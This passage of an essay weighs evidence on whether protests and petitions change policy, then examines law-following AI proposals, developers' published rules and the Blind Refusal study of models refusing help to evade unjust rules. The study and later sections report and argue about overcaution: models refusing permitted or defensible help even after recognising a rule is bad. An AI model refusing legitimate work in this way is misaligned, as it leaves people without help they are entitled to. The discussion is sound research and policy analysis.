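Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, used mobile phone data to estimate how many people from each county travelled to nearly 4,000 protests. The Green Party's vote share rose by 0.76 percentage points more in counties with one standard deviation more protest. A second estimate, based on rainfall on the first global strike day, 15 March 2019, was 0.43 points, with a 95 per cent range from just above zero to 0.85. A more standard version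 of the same calculation gave 2.3 points but was not statistically significant, so the rainfall estimates add only modest support.

Either way, the effect was small next to the Greens' overall rise. The party gained 6.3 points in elections from 2019 to 2021, and the ifo Institute, a German research institute involved in the work, attributes about 0.45 of them to the protests. Fabel and colleagues found the link with voting intentions only among parents living with children, which suggests that pupils persuaded their parents. *Environmental protests and political behaviour*, another study of the movement, also found a positive effect on voting, which grew with repeated exposure to protests.

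None of this shows what skipping school added. It probably brought more publicity than a Saturday march would have, but the researchers had no comparable Saturday movement to test that against. The movement also shrank. Police estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people attended a Berlin strike before the 2025 election, compared with about 20,000 in 2021, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants*.

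Lawful marches can also reduce a candidate's vote. Tojerow (2022), in *Is Demonstrating against the Far Right Worth It?*, used rainfall to estimate the effect of the 2002 French marches against Jean-Marie Le Pen, the far-right presidential candidate. Larger marches reduced both abstention and the vote for Le Pen. They did not decide the result, since Jacques Chirac won with 82 per cent of the vote.

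### Marches that changed little

Researchers usually study marches that were already famous, and journals may prefer papers that find an effect. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) reduced the bias toward famous marches by starting from a database of nearly all American protests. They identified 14 movements between 2017 and 2022, on subjects such as gun control, immigration and the environment. They looked for changes in national opinion when each movement began, and compared places with a lot of protest to places with little.

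The protests produced plenty of online activity but, with one exception, no detectable change in opinion or votes. The estimates were precise, so a lack of data alone does not explain this result. Streyczek notes that Gethin and Pons think thin media coverage is a likely reason. Their study is a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, but its breadth makes it a better guide to the typical march than any study of a single movement.

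The exception was the wave of protests after George Floyd's murder, which shifted views on racial discrimination and won votes for the Democrats. Because that wave mixed peaceful and violent protest, it is weak evidence about the effect of either alone. Its policy gains were fragile. The Spokesman-Review's *The No Kings protests keep growing. Are they having an impact?* reports that New York and Austin cut their police budgets after the protests and restored them a year later.

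The marches against the Iraq war are the best-known failure. On 15 February 2003 millions of people marched in hundreds of cities. Police estimated the London march at 750,000 people, and the organisers at up to two million. The invasion began less than five weeks later. In Parliament, 139 Labour MPs backed an amendment saying the case for war was unproven, but the government won easily with Conservative support.

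Luders's two costs help explain this. Tony Blair had already sent troops to the Gulf, and backing out would have meant a break with Washington. The marchers could threaten him only with an election two years away, which Labour won with a much smaller majority. But the marches' failure does not show that breaking the law would have worked. In March 2003 activists broke into RAF Fairford, an air base in England, and damaged vehicles that supported American bombers, but this did not stop the war either.

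On 1 March 2003, Turkey's parliament narrowly failed to approve the passage of American troops to Iraq while a large crowd protested in Ankara. Most Turks had opposed the war for months, so the vote might have gone the same way without the protest.

Marchers have even less leverage when the government can tamper with elections. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that protest against democratic erosion makes a lasting difference only if it affects election results or leads to institutional limits on the executive. In Georgia, tens of thousands of people protested from 2023 against a restrictive law on civil society groups, and later against the government's retreat from joining the European Union. The government apparently manipulated the 2024 election, violently dispersed demonstrators and criminalized more kinds of protest.

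It is too early to say what the "No Kings" protests against Trump's second administration have achieved. An estimate listed by Harvard's Ash Center puts attendance on the second day of protest, in October 2025, at 5 to 6.5 million, which would make it one of the largest in American history. Vergano reports in *U.S. Protesters Increasingly Reject Political Violence, ‘No Kings’ Survey Finds* that the events were peaceful and that anti-Trump protests have spread further into areas that voted for him.

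Most of the research so far on the No Kings protests describes the marchers or public opinion after a march. American University researchers surveyed people at the protests about their motives and political beliefs. Indivisible's *National Survey on No Kings 3 Protests* (2026) found more support than opposition among 3,000 voters, but Indivisible helps to organise the protests. Brookings' *What the No Kings Day protest reveals about support for political violence* (2025) found that support for political violence was 20 per cent just after the second protest, almost the same as a year earlier. None of these surveys can separate the effect of the protests from the effect of what Trump's government was doing at the time.

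### What politicians respond to

For *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian national and regional politicians television news reports about a demonstration. They varied the marchers' worthiness (whether they seemed respectable), unity, numbers and commitment, which the sociologist Charles Tilly had thought important. The reports affected how important the politicians thought the issue was, what position they took and what they said they would do about it. Numbers and unity had the most effect.

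This is encouraging for organisers of lawful protest, because a permitted march can show numbers and unity as well as an illegal one can, and usually attracts more people. Risking arrest mainly shows commitment, which mattered less to the politicians. But they were reacting to a news report, and a legislator who says he will raise an issue may still vote with his party. Wouters argues in *Getting Public Opinion on their Side?* that marchers win over the public when they show the same four qualities and are also diverse.

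Politicians may treat a large march as a rough opinion poll, but the Tea Party results suggest that rallies also influence them in another way. Madestam and colleagues conclude that the rallies changed local politics itself, giving legislators a larger and better organised movement to worry about. Rain on the day is unrelated to what voters want, so any legislator who had misread a small, wet rally as a sign of weak support should have corrected the mistake as polls and letters came in. Yet the voting gap between legislators from wet and dry districts did not shrink in 2010.

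### Petitions

Petitioners often fail to get what they ask for, but they may gain recruits. In the 1830s American abolitionists sent Congress thousands of petitions, many asking it to end slavery in the District of Columbia. From 1836 to 1844 the House set these petitions aside without debate under a "gag rule", and Congress did not end slavery in the District until 1862.

In *Recruitment by Petition* (2016), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that petitions also help organisers find supporters. A canvasser has to talk to neighbours one at a time, and comes home with a list of people who agree. Organisers can then ask those people to give money, join a society or canvass the next street. The gag rule kept petitions off the floor of the House, but abolitionists still had the lists, and the rule gave them a second grievance about the right to petition.

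Carpenter and Colin Moore studied more than 8,500 antislavery petitions for *When Canvassers Became Activists* (2014). Women collected at least 50 per cent more signatures than men who took the same request around the same places. Many of the women who canvassed went on to lead campaigns for women's rights and other reforms. Women who were already keen on politics were presumably more likely to canvass, so canvassing can't fully explain their later activism, but it gave women who couldn't vote practice in organising.

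Online petitions are much easier to start, but most attract few signatures. Scott Hale, Helen Margetts and Taha Yasseri tracked more than 8,000 petitions on the British prime minister's website in *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street Website* (2013). About 94 per cent failed to reach the 500 signatures needed for an official response. Those that reached 500 usually grew quickly, and the number of signatures on the first day predicted the final total well.

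Reaching a threshold is also a low standard of success. On Parliament's current site, petitions get a reply from the government at 10,000 signatures and become eligible for debate at 100,000. In 2019 more than six million people signed a petition to cancel Brexit. Parliament debated it, and the government refused. A signature that takes thirty seconds is weak evidence that the signer will do anything else. Unlike Carpenter's canvassers, most people who sign online never meet an organiser.

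### The threat of something worse

A lawful march may get some of its force from what officials fear will happen if they ignore it. In *No Kings, No Costs*, Pockets of Resistance makes a version of this argument about the "No Kings" protests, complaining that peaceful protest without tension is too easy to ignore. The Tea Party is a good counterexample, because its rallies blocked nothing and there is little sign that Congress feared riots. Democrats feared losing their seats, a threat the protesters could carry out lawfully.

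People without the vote can't threaten to vote officials out themselves, so they are more likely to depend on the fear of disorder. The March on Washington in August 1963 was lawful, but it came after the Birmingham campaign and the unrest that followed in other cities. Officials would probably have paid the same march less attention in a calm year, though nobody can be sure.

In 1830 and 1831, farm labourers in southern and eastern England, hardly any of whom could vote, burned hayricks and smashed threshing machines in the Swing riots. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each English constituency and compared them with the results of the 1831 election. Candidates who favoured extending the vote did better where there had been more riots nearby. The new Parliament passed the Great Reform Act in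 1832.

Local discontent may have caused both the riots and some of the votes, but the result fits the idea that property owners accepted lawful reform partly because they feared worse. The labourers mostly wanted higher wages and an end to threshing machines, so the reformers benefited from a threat they had not made and could not have called off. The Act still left most of the rioters without a vote.

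## What AI assistants bound by law will and will not help with

Organisers of petitions, marches and rallies can now hand much of the routine work to an AI system, such as drafting leaflets, scheduling volunteers and filling in permit applications. The same skills would be useful for planning a sit-in. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a new field called legal alignment, whose founding question is whether AI agents should be law-abiding, and why.

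### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed proposal for AI agents, meaning systems that take actions on a computer as well as producing text. It mainly concerns future agents as capable as human experts. A law-following agent would work loyally for its user but refuse illegal orders, and it would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about the alternative, an "AI henchman" that breaks the law whenever this helps its user and it expects to get away with it.

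The proposal is aimed mainly at governments. Officials may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI agent would not necessarily have either reason to refuse. Suing the government afterwards is often difficult because officials have legal immunity. O'Keefe and his co-authors therefore want governments to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it. They are unsure whether this requirement is justified elsewhere, so their argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to a chatbot advising a student group. The proposal might even benefit protesters, since a police department's agent would have to refuse an order to break up a constitutionally protected march.

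Some users are malicious, so an agent needs limits that its user can't remove. Developers could base those limits on their own values, but they are a small and unrepresentative group. In 2024 Google tried to make its image generator show more diverse people, and as a result it produced racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Many critics took this as evidence of political bias. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law is a more legitimate source of limits, because elected legislatures write it and independent courts interpret it. People also broadly agree on where to find the law, but have no such agreement about ethics.

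The argument from legitimacy is weakest where people have the most reason to disobey. Alabama passed its boycott statute while keeping most of its black citizens from voting, so the statute hardly expressed their consent. O'Keefe and his co-authors accept that the law's moral legitimacy is imperfect, and claim only that in a republic the law has more of it than any other single source of values.

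They don't want perfect obedience either. They think it is much more important for agents to avoid murder than jaywalking, and that agents should perhaps sometimes take actions that may turn out to be illegal. They also write that "some amount of disobedience is likely necessary for the evolution of legal systems". But they leave open which laws an agent should follow and how strictly, and most civil disobedience involves offences between jaywalking and murder in seriousness, such as trespass.

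An AI agent also needs a way to decide what the law is. One option in the literature is to predict how a court would rule, but for the Montgomery boycott the prediction would have depended on the court and the decade.

### Breaking the law and helping someone who will

A rule that an AI assistant must not break the law is different from a rule that it must not help anyone who plans to break the law. The rules overlap because helping with a crime can itself be a crime.

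In the United States, a person who actively helps with a crime, intending it to happen, can generally be convicted of the crime itself. Providing general information that someone later misuses is usually not enough. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the First Amendment also protects people who urge others to break the law, unless they mean to cause immediate lawless action and are likely to succeed. Detailed instructions get less protection. In 1997 a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher conceded for the purposes of the case that it had meant to help criminals.

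English law is stricter in some respects. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, people can commit an offence by doing something capable of helping with a crime if they believe the crime will happen and their act will help, even if nobody commits the crime. They have a defence if they acted reasonably.

For a sit-in on private property, American law gives roughly these answers:

| Help with the sit-in | Could a person lawfully give it? |
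|---|---|
| Explaining the penalty for trespass | Yes |
| Writing a speech in favour of sit-ins | Almost always |
| Finding lawyers and raising bail money | Generally |
| Assigning volunteers to seats and times | Probably not |
| Hacking the shop's security cameras | No |

An assistant that followed the law on aiding crimes would give the first three kinds of help and refuse the last two, while one that turned away anyone planning to break the law would refuse all five. The difference matters a lot to organisers because much of the work of civil disobedience is legal.

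These laws bind people and companies, and AI systems currently have no legal duties of their own. O'Keefe and colleagues propose changing the law to impose some. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) also describes a simpler approach, in which developers design a system to follow the rules that would apply to a human in its place. Someone would still have to choose the jurisdiction, which could be that of the user, the developer, the servers or the people affected. This choice could determine whether the assistant helps a protester in a dictatorship.

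### Unjust laws

Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a "critical lower bound" that complements other ways of making AI safe and ethical. Its supporters don't claim that every law is just. This approach works well when the law permits something harmful, because a developer can add restrictions. It is less helpful when the law forbids something good, because adding restrictions can't make an assistant more willing to help.

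Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should be as competent as possible within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, even where these conflict with what people prefer. On lawfulness, they worry mainly that AI could undermine the predictable, impartial rules that societies depend on, for instance by helping people fabricate evidence or pay bribes. They treat unjust laws as a separate problem, and point out that most lawbreaking is self-interested and unrelated to civil disobedience.

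They are surely right about most lawbreaking, but this is a poor reason to refuse a request that clearly concerns civil disobedience. Their own standard also counts selective enforcement as a failure of the rule of law, so by that standard Alabama's one-sided use of its boycott statute undermined the rule of law.

A better argument for a firm rule is that an assistant usually can't check what users tell it. If it helped anyone who described a law as unjust, fraudsters would soon learn to describe laws that way. Claims about public protests are easier to check than claims about most lawbreaking, but an assistant may hear about a protest only from the person planning it.

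Following the law too strictly also has problems. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, compare automated compliance to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for laws they support, such as traffic laws. Legislators may also write a rule expecting officials to enforce it only occasionally, and an AI that always obeyed it could make it much more restrictive than they intended. The proceedings therefore suggest that there are many laws that AI agents should probably not obey perfectly, though they summarise a discussion and don't claim that the participants agreed.

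An AI assistant that applied Alabama's boycott statute consistently would have been more even-handed than the state's prosecutors, because it would have turned away the White Citizens' Councils as well as the Montgomery Improvement Association. But the Councils had the state government's support, so they would have needed the assistant's help less.

### Developers' published rules

AI companies already publish rules about how their models should treat the law. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes the rule of law among many values that Claude should weigh against one another. It also absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to create biological weapons, but nonviolent lawbreaking is not one of them. Anthropic wants Claude to treat harm it causes directly as worse than harm that someone else freely chooses to cause with its help. In Anthropic's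 analogy, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar.

Anthropic also wants Claude's conscience to be a backstop in case the law permits something terrible, and compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. But these passages are about refusing to take part in wrongdoing, so they give Claude a reason not to help suppress a protest and much less guidance on whether to help protesters break an unjust law.

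The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec contain one rule against the assistant itself engaging in illegal activity and another against it helping users with illicit behaviour, including acts against other people or their property. The second rule would probably cover helping to plan a sit-in on private property.

A user's stated purpose can also matter. In one of OpenAI's examples, from the 2024 version, a shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods to look out for them. The assistant should answer the shopkeeper but refuse someone who wants to steal. This is sensible for theft, but it puts civil disobedience at a disadvantage, because people who say they plan to break a law are easier to refuse than people who hide it.

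### The Blind Refusal study

Published rules don't show how models behave in practice. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models distinguish rules that deserve obedience from rules that don't. In the paper, "blind refusal" means refusing to help someone break a rule regardless of whether the rule is defensible.

An AI model wrote the study's 1,290 requests for help evading a rule, in the informal style of people asking for advice online. In 209 control requests, the rule was fair and the user had no good excuse. In the others, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule was unjust or absurd, officials applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. Automated checks rejected cases in which a political moderate would not immediately see the problem, as well as requests for forgery, which a model would have a separate reason to refuse.

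The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families. They used another model, GPT-5.4, to judge whether each answer gave the user enough help to evade the rule. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 200 judgements and agreed with nearly all of them.

The models helped with 24.6 per cent of the requests about defective rules and 4.2 per cent of the controls, so they distinguished between good and bad rules but usually refused both kinds of request. Many requests needed knowledge that could be dangerous elsewhere, such as how to defeat a lock. When the researchers left these out, the models still refused 59.6 per cent of the remaining requests about defective rules.

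The models varied widely. The table gives the percentage of requests that six of them helped with:

| Model | Defective rules | Controls | Defective rules, no dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 58.0 | 33.5 | 83.3 |
| Grok-4-fast | 41.1 | 5.3 | 62.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8 | 3.8 | 64.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.1 | 2.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 14.8 | 0.0 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking mode | 9.7 | 0.0 | 18.8 |

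Grok-4 helped most often, but it also helped with a third of the controls, so much of its helpfulness was general permissiveness. Grok-4-fast, from the same company, was much better at distinguishing defective-rule requests from controls. GPT-5.4 helped with 9.9 per cent of the defective-rule requests without extra reasoning, and adding it made little difference.

Models often refused even after discussing what was wrong with the rule. GPT-5.4 found such discussion in 57.5 per cent of the answers about defective rules, although the human reviewers thought its count was too generous. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models can often recognise a bad rule but don't act on that recognition. This seems broadly right, but some refusals had other reasons. In one case, a doctor wanted to create hidden patient records so that the hospital's system would not report patients to immigration officials.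 Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused partly because duplicate records could cause medication errors.

The responses this study counts as refusals also include a good deal of lawful help. One user left water in the desert for refugees, in defiance of a new law, and wanted to disable the GPS tracker on his truck. GPT-5.4 Mini refused, but offered to look into legal protections for humanitarian aid and suggested established groups with legal support. The study counts this as a refusal because the user still couldn't do what he had asked for help with.

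In other cases, the models seem to have refused requests that an assistant limited only by law could have helped with. Only about a fifth of the requests concern government rules. The rest involve landlords, employers, churches and other private authorities. Breaking their rules is often not a crime, though the way someone breaks them can be. One landlord had told tenants to report on a Somali family's visitors through an app. GPT-5.4 Nano refused to help a tenant send false "all clear" reports, although it is hard to see what crime that would be.

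### What the study shows about protest

Pattison and colleagues list civil disobedience among 13 kinds of justified exception, defining it as a public breach of a rule meant to expose injustice and prompt reform. Their example is a group of tenants who openly refuse to pay an unfair rent increase. Collective breach, such as a walkout by warehouse workers, is another of the 13. The paper reports no separate results for either. The models helped with 22.7 per cent of requests involving justified exceptions, the lowest rate for any type of defective rule, but there were only 244 of these requests. If they were spread evenly across the 13 kinds, about 19 concerned civil disobedience.

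Most of the requests are about evading a rule privately, often undetected. Organisers of civil disobedience usually want people to know what they are doing, so they have less need for hidden records or disabled trackers. They need leaflets, training and legal advice. The researchers deliberately excluded requests for help with lawful challenges, such as writing a complaint, so the study can't show how often models would help with the lawful parts of an illegal protest.

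It also leaves out disputed cases. Many white southerners in 1960 would have defended a shopkeeper's right to choose his customers. If the moderate person judging whether an injustice was obvious had been one of them, the lunch-counter sit-ins might have failed the test. Climate roadblocks would probably fail it today. Models may well be less willing to help when people disagree about the cause, but the study didn't measure this.

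In *Blind Refusal*, a post about the study in the Philosophy of Computing newsletter, Pattison and Lazar announced a follow-up on requests for help evading authoritarian orders and said the models were again too deferential to authority. These requests are closer to political resistance than those in the original study, though evading an order is still different from organising a public protest against it. The original study tested models available in early 2026, and those released since may behave differently.

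## Estimating the moral change forgone under lawful assistance

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much moral change society would lose if AI assistants helped only with lawful action, though the worry has appeared in print. In 2023 the legal scholar Bart Custers argued that using technology to enforce the law perfectly impedes the development of legal systems, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite him in their workshop proceedings.

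A rough estimate is still possible. It multiplies four shares:

- **L (lawbreaking):** of the moral change that movements bring about, the share that would disappear if they gave up unlawful tactics. L is negative if those tactics do more harm than good.
- **A (AI help):** the share of those tactics' effect that rests on work organisers would give to an AI.
- **R (refusal):** the share of that work that a law-bound assistant would refuse.
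- **S (no substitute):** the share of the refused work that neither people nor other models would do instead.

Suppose movements would win 100 equally valuable reforms, and 30 of them need lawbreaking. AI does essential work for 9 of the 30. A law-bound assistant refuses the work behind 3.6 of those, and organisers find another way to do half of it. The loss is 1.8 reforms out of 100. The table shows this case and two others, all of them illustrations and not findings:

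| Case | L | A | R | S | Change forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited reliance on AI | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.8% |
| Heavy reliance on AI | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 32% |
| Lawbreaking backfires | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.6% (a gain) |

Halving any one share halves the estimate, and if any share is close to zero, the estimate is too. S already allows for people doing the work in the AI's place, so A has to include work that organisers would give to an AI even if they could do it themselves. Otherwise the estimate counts that substitution twice.

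The estimate covers only worthwhile change, so it omits a benefit of refusal. Under the same rule, the AI would also refuse to help people who break the law for bad causes, such as the mobs that kept black children out of white schools.

### How much change depends on breaking the law

Data on southern lunch counters allow a rough calculation of L. By the end of 1961, 41 of the 66 cities with early sit-ins had desegregated a counter, and Biggs and Andrews estimated that a sit-in multiplied a city's odds of doing so by 4.8. Dividing the actual odds of 41 to 25 by 4.8 implies that about 25 per cent of these cities, or 17, would have desegregated a counter without a sit-in. Sit-ins would then account for about 24 of the 90 southern cities that desegregated a counter, which makes L about 0.27. This figure is very uncertain, since the same calculation with the range for the 1960 estimate gives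 values from 0.07 to 0.39.

Even the 0.27 figure could be too high, because it counts the effects of lawful pickets and boycotts as effects of sit-ins, or too low, because it excludes any spread to other cities.

L is probably much higher under dictatorships, where almost any serious opposition is illegal. In democracies the evidence is mixed. Just Stop Oil's roadblocks had little measurable effect on support for climate policies, and long sabotage campaigns have produced few clear policy gains. The riots of 1968 probably lost the Democrats votes, so L may be negative for some violent protest, though the Los Angeles riot of 1992 seems to have increased votes for school funding nearby.

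The authorities can also raise L without the movement doing anything differently, as Alabama did when it indicted the Montgomery boycotters.

### The work behind a sit-in

R depends on what organisers ask for, and most of the work behind a sit-in is legal. Before the Nashville sit-ins of 1960, James Lawson, a divinity student, ran workshops in which volunteers practised staying calm while others insulted and shoved them. Other people had to write leaflets, talk to reporters, raise bail and find lawyers. An assistant that followed the American law on aiding crimes could do a good deal of this:

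| Task | Could a lawful assistant help? |
|---|---|
| Training | Yes for nonviolent discipline in general, less clearly for rehearsing a particular trespass |
| Leaflets | Yes if they explain the grievance, probably not if they assign people to a counter |
| Press | Yes |
| Bail | Yes |
| Legal defence | Yes |
| The trespass itself | No |

If the six tasks mattered equally, and the assistant refused half of the training, half of the leaflet work and all of the trespass, R would be (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) ÷ 6, or 0.33. That is close to the 0.4 in the limited-reliance case. The 0.33 may be too high, because AI can contribute little to the trespass when people have to do the sitting themselves. An assistant that turned away anyone planning to break the law would refuse all six tasks, and R would be 1.

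Counting the tasks an assistant would refuse can also understate the loss, because a campaign can fail for lack of one thing. In Birmingham in 1963, bail for arrested protesters used up the campaign's money within weeks. If an assistant had refused to help raise more and nobody else could do it, its help with leaflets would not have made up for the missing bail money.

Pattison and colleagues measured a refusal rate of about three-quarters, which is close to the 0.8 in the heavy-reliance case. But their figure mostly concerns private evasion, so it is a poor guide to these tasks. An AI would probably refuse requests for press releases less often, and an organiser can ask for a leaflet on segregation without mentioning a sit-in.

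### How organisers use AI

The sit-ins of 1960 reached more than 60 cities in about ten weeks without any AI, so A has to be estimated from how organisers work now rather than from history.

The most detailed figures come from *AI Usage and Attitudes in the Climate Movement* (Pollex, 2026), a survey of 152 people, most of them staff of climate organisations in the United States. A quarter used AI for work at least once a day, and a third never used it for work. Organisers were the most likely never to use it, at 45 per cent.

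About half the respondents said AI had helped their organisation summarise or analyse long texts, and 40 per cent said it had helped with internal documents such as memos. Only 29 per cent said it had helped with material for the public, and none reported a benefit from uses such as chatbots for members. The most common gain was less time on boring work, which 62 per cent reported. Only 28 per cent thought AI had led to better plans or products.

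It is hard to justify an A of 0.3 from this evidence. A campaign's success rarely depends on someone saving an afternoon of note-taking. The survey may understate use, since one respondent admitted to using AI at work and pretending not to. Climate groups also have an unusual reason to avoid AI, because many of them campaign against data centres.

Other sources suggest wider but still shallow use. *Progressives for AI*, a site that argues for adoption, says that 78 per cent of progressive nonprofits used generative AI for fundraising, marketing or advocacy in a single year. The figure is second-hand and counts an organisation that tried a chatbot once the same as one that relies on it daily. Interviews for *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) found that staff mostly used AI for tasks that were already digital, text-heavy, standardised and fairly low-risk, none of which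 describes teaching a nervous student how to take a punch. When staff used AI for outreach, they reworked the drafts themselves.

Many organisers also want to keep it this way. Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian (2026), in *AI for Democracy Movements*, report on a December 2025 workshop where activists, scholars and technologists broadly agreed that AI should handle labour-intensive jobs, such as data cleaning and outreach logistics, while people keep control of strategy. Some activists already go further. The Ash Center's *Using AI Now to Improve Movements' Effectiveness* describes its author's almost daily use of AI for strategy as well as research, and recommends AI to other activists for training and planning.

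For most movements today, A is probably well below 0.3. A value of 0.9 would need a large change in how they work.

### Other models and willing volunteers

S is low if people can easily get the same help elsewhere. One alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run once its developer releases it. The developer can't withdraw copies that have already been downloaded, or see what people ask them. According to the Ash Center's guide, many people recommend open-source models to activists for greater control over security.

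But an open-weight model may still refuse to help. Three of the seven model families that Pattison and colleagues tested were open-weight (Qwen, GLM and Nemotron), and the large Qwen model helped with defective rules less often than Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Users can retrain an open-weight model to refuse less, which takes some skill, or download a version that someone else has retrained, which takes some trust in that person.

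Many organisers also stay with the tools they know. Niederman (2026), in *Organizing, Technology, and Developing Collective Practice*, analysed 37 complete survey responses from left-wing organisations in 15 countries. Respondents were keen on open-source software, yet 62.5 per cent relied mainly on commercial products. Organisers repeatedly had trouble moving activists even from WhatsApp to Slack. The survey was small and covered digital tools of all kinds, but it suggests that a free alternative can exist for years without people using it.

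A volunteer is the better substitute for most tasks on the sit-in list. People wrote leaflets and press releases long before chatbots, and a group that can find students willing to go to jail can presumably find one willing to write a leaflet. The volunteer does lose an evening that could have gone to recruiting. An S of 0.5 seems high for leaflets, though it may be reasonable for legal research in a town where no lawyer will take the case.

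### Why the shares are not independent

The shares tend to rise and fall together, so multiplying their averages is risky. When a dictatorship bans opposition, L rises because movements can achieve little lawfully. R also rises, because leaflets that are legal elsewhere become illegal and a law-bound assistant won't help with them.

Suppose half of all movement-driven change happens in democracies, where L is 0.1 and R is 0.2, and half under dictatorships, where L is 0.9 and R is 0.8. L and R both average 0.5, and the product of those averages is 0.25. Multiplying L by R within each half gives 0.02 and 0.72, which average 0.37. If A and S are the same everywhere, multiplying the averages understates the loss by about a third.

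Other links work in the opposite direction. The more one assistant refuses, the more reason organisers have to look for another, so a high R can lower S. This effect disappears if every developer adopts the same rule or a government requires it. Refusal may also push some movements towards lawful tactics that turn out to work, in which case less of the change in L is lost. For these reasons it is better to estimate the four shares separately for each kind of movement than to seek a single number for all movements.

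### A rule against violence

A developer could instead tell an assistant not to help with violence, whether or not the action is legal. The two rules treat some actions very differently:

| Action | Rule against helping illegality | Rule against helping violence |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted march | Allows help | Allows help |
| Peaceful march under a ban | Forbids help | Allows help |
| Lunch-counter sit-in | Forbids help | Allows help |
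| Burning an empty building | Forbids help | Depends on whether property counts |
| Riot | Forbids help | Forbids help |
| Bribing an official | Forbids help | Allows help |

For protest alone, the rule against violence probably forgoes less. If the L of 0.3 in the limited-reliance case consists of 0.35 from nonviolent lawbreaking and −0.05 from violence (both invented), and the other shares are unchanged, the rule against illegality reduces moral change by 1.8 per cent. The rule against violence removes only the −0.05, so it increases moral change by 0.3 per cent. That rule could do worse in countries where armed revolt is the only realistic way to remove a government, since about a quarter of the violent campaigns in the original NAVCO data succeeded.

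No developer would use the rule against violence on its own, because it would allow help with nonviolent fraud, theft and bribery, as the last row of the table shows. A more realistic version would keep a general rule against helping with crime and make an exception for public protest that injures nobody and destroys nothing.

Any exception lets an AI decide which laws to follow. Kolt and colleagues warn that this discretion could make the law less certain, undermine its equal application and eventually erode the rule of law. They also think a well-aligned system would clearly not comply with some unjust laws, and mention international human rights law as one possible standard. That standard gives some support to an exception for peaceful protest, because the UN Human Rights Committee said in 2020 that the right of peaceful assembly can cover nonviolent collective civil disobedience.

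An exception for nonviolent protest is more practical than one for protest against injustice, because the assistant has to judge what people plan to do rather than whether their cause is good. It could therefore treat a climate roadblock and an anti-abortion sit-in alike. Users could lie to qualify for either exception. The harder problem is deciding what counts as harm, because a roadblock that injures nobody can still delay an ambulance.

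### Delay instead of loss

Some reforms won through illegal protest would have come later anyway, and for these the loss is better measured in years of delay. The Civil Rights Act outlawed segregated lunch counters in July 1964, so sit-ins that desegregated a city's counters in the summer of 1960 brought the change forward by about four years.

The estimated delay from refusal is those four years multiplied by A, R and S. The limited-reliance values give 4 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.24 years, or about three months. In a city with 10,000 black residents, that adds up to 2,400 person-years of segregation. The heavy-reliance values give about two years and seven months. These are averages, so most campaigns might lose no time while a few lose many years.

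The three-month figure assumes that the law would have changed in 1964 regardless. But Congress passed the Act partly because of unlawful protest in Birmingham, so without any lawbreaking the wait might have been much longer. A delay can also become permanent. If Piven and Cloward are right that governments make concessions only when they are electorally vulnerable, a movement that is ready a year late may miss its chance.

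### What lawful AI help adds

A law-bound assistant would still help with lawful campaigns. In the limited-reliance case, 70 per cent of movement-driven change would still happen without lawbreaking, so its help would have to increase that part by only 2.6 per cent to make up for the 1.8 per cent loss. In the heavy-reliance case, lawful change would have to grow by about 65 per cent to make up for the loss.

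There are early examples of useful lawful help. Semafor's *Kenyan protesters are using AI in their anti-government fight* (2024) reports that activists created a chatbot called Corrupt Politicians GPT during Kenya's 2024 protests against a tax bill. Protesters could enter an official's name and get a list of corruption allegations from court filings, audits and news reports. Global Voices' *How Kenyans are using AI during protests* (2025) describes these lists as a source of talking points for rallies. The government dropped the bill, but only after a crowd had broken into parliament, so it is impossible to say what the chatbot contributed. In the United States, The Forge reports that a grassroots group used AI to answer a flood of emails from people asking how to join a national mobilisation. The replies may have brought out people who would otherwise have lost interest.

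Unlike the four-share estimate, this offset compares a world with law-bound AI to a world without AI. Movements could well be better off with law-bound AI. But an assistant without the rule would give the same lawful help and some unlawful help too, so the offset doesn't reduce the moral change forgone because of the rule.

A movement's opponents get lawful help as well. The Ash Center notes that social movements have been slower to adopt AI than governments and companies. If a company uses AI to answer a boycott as effectively as activists use it to organise one, the net gain could be close to zero.

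### If movements come to rely on AI

The 32 per cent figure holds only if AI does nearly all the work behind unlawful tactics and organisers have almost no other source of help. Neither is true now, but the first could lead to the second. A group that lets an AI write every leaflet and answer every volunteer for ten years may have nobody left who knows how to do that work. Participants in the workshop that Chenoweth and colleagues describe worried that overreliance could erode the personal relationships that make movements resilient. That would weaken lawful campaigns too.

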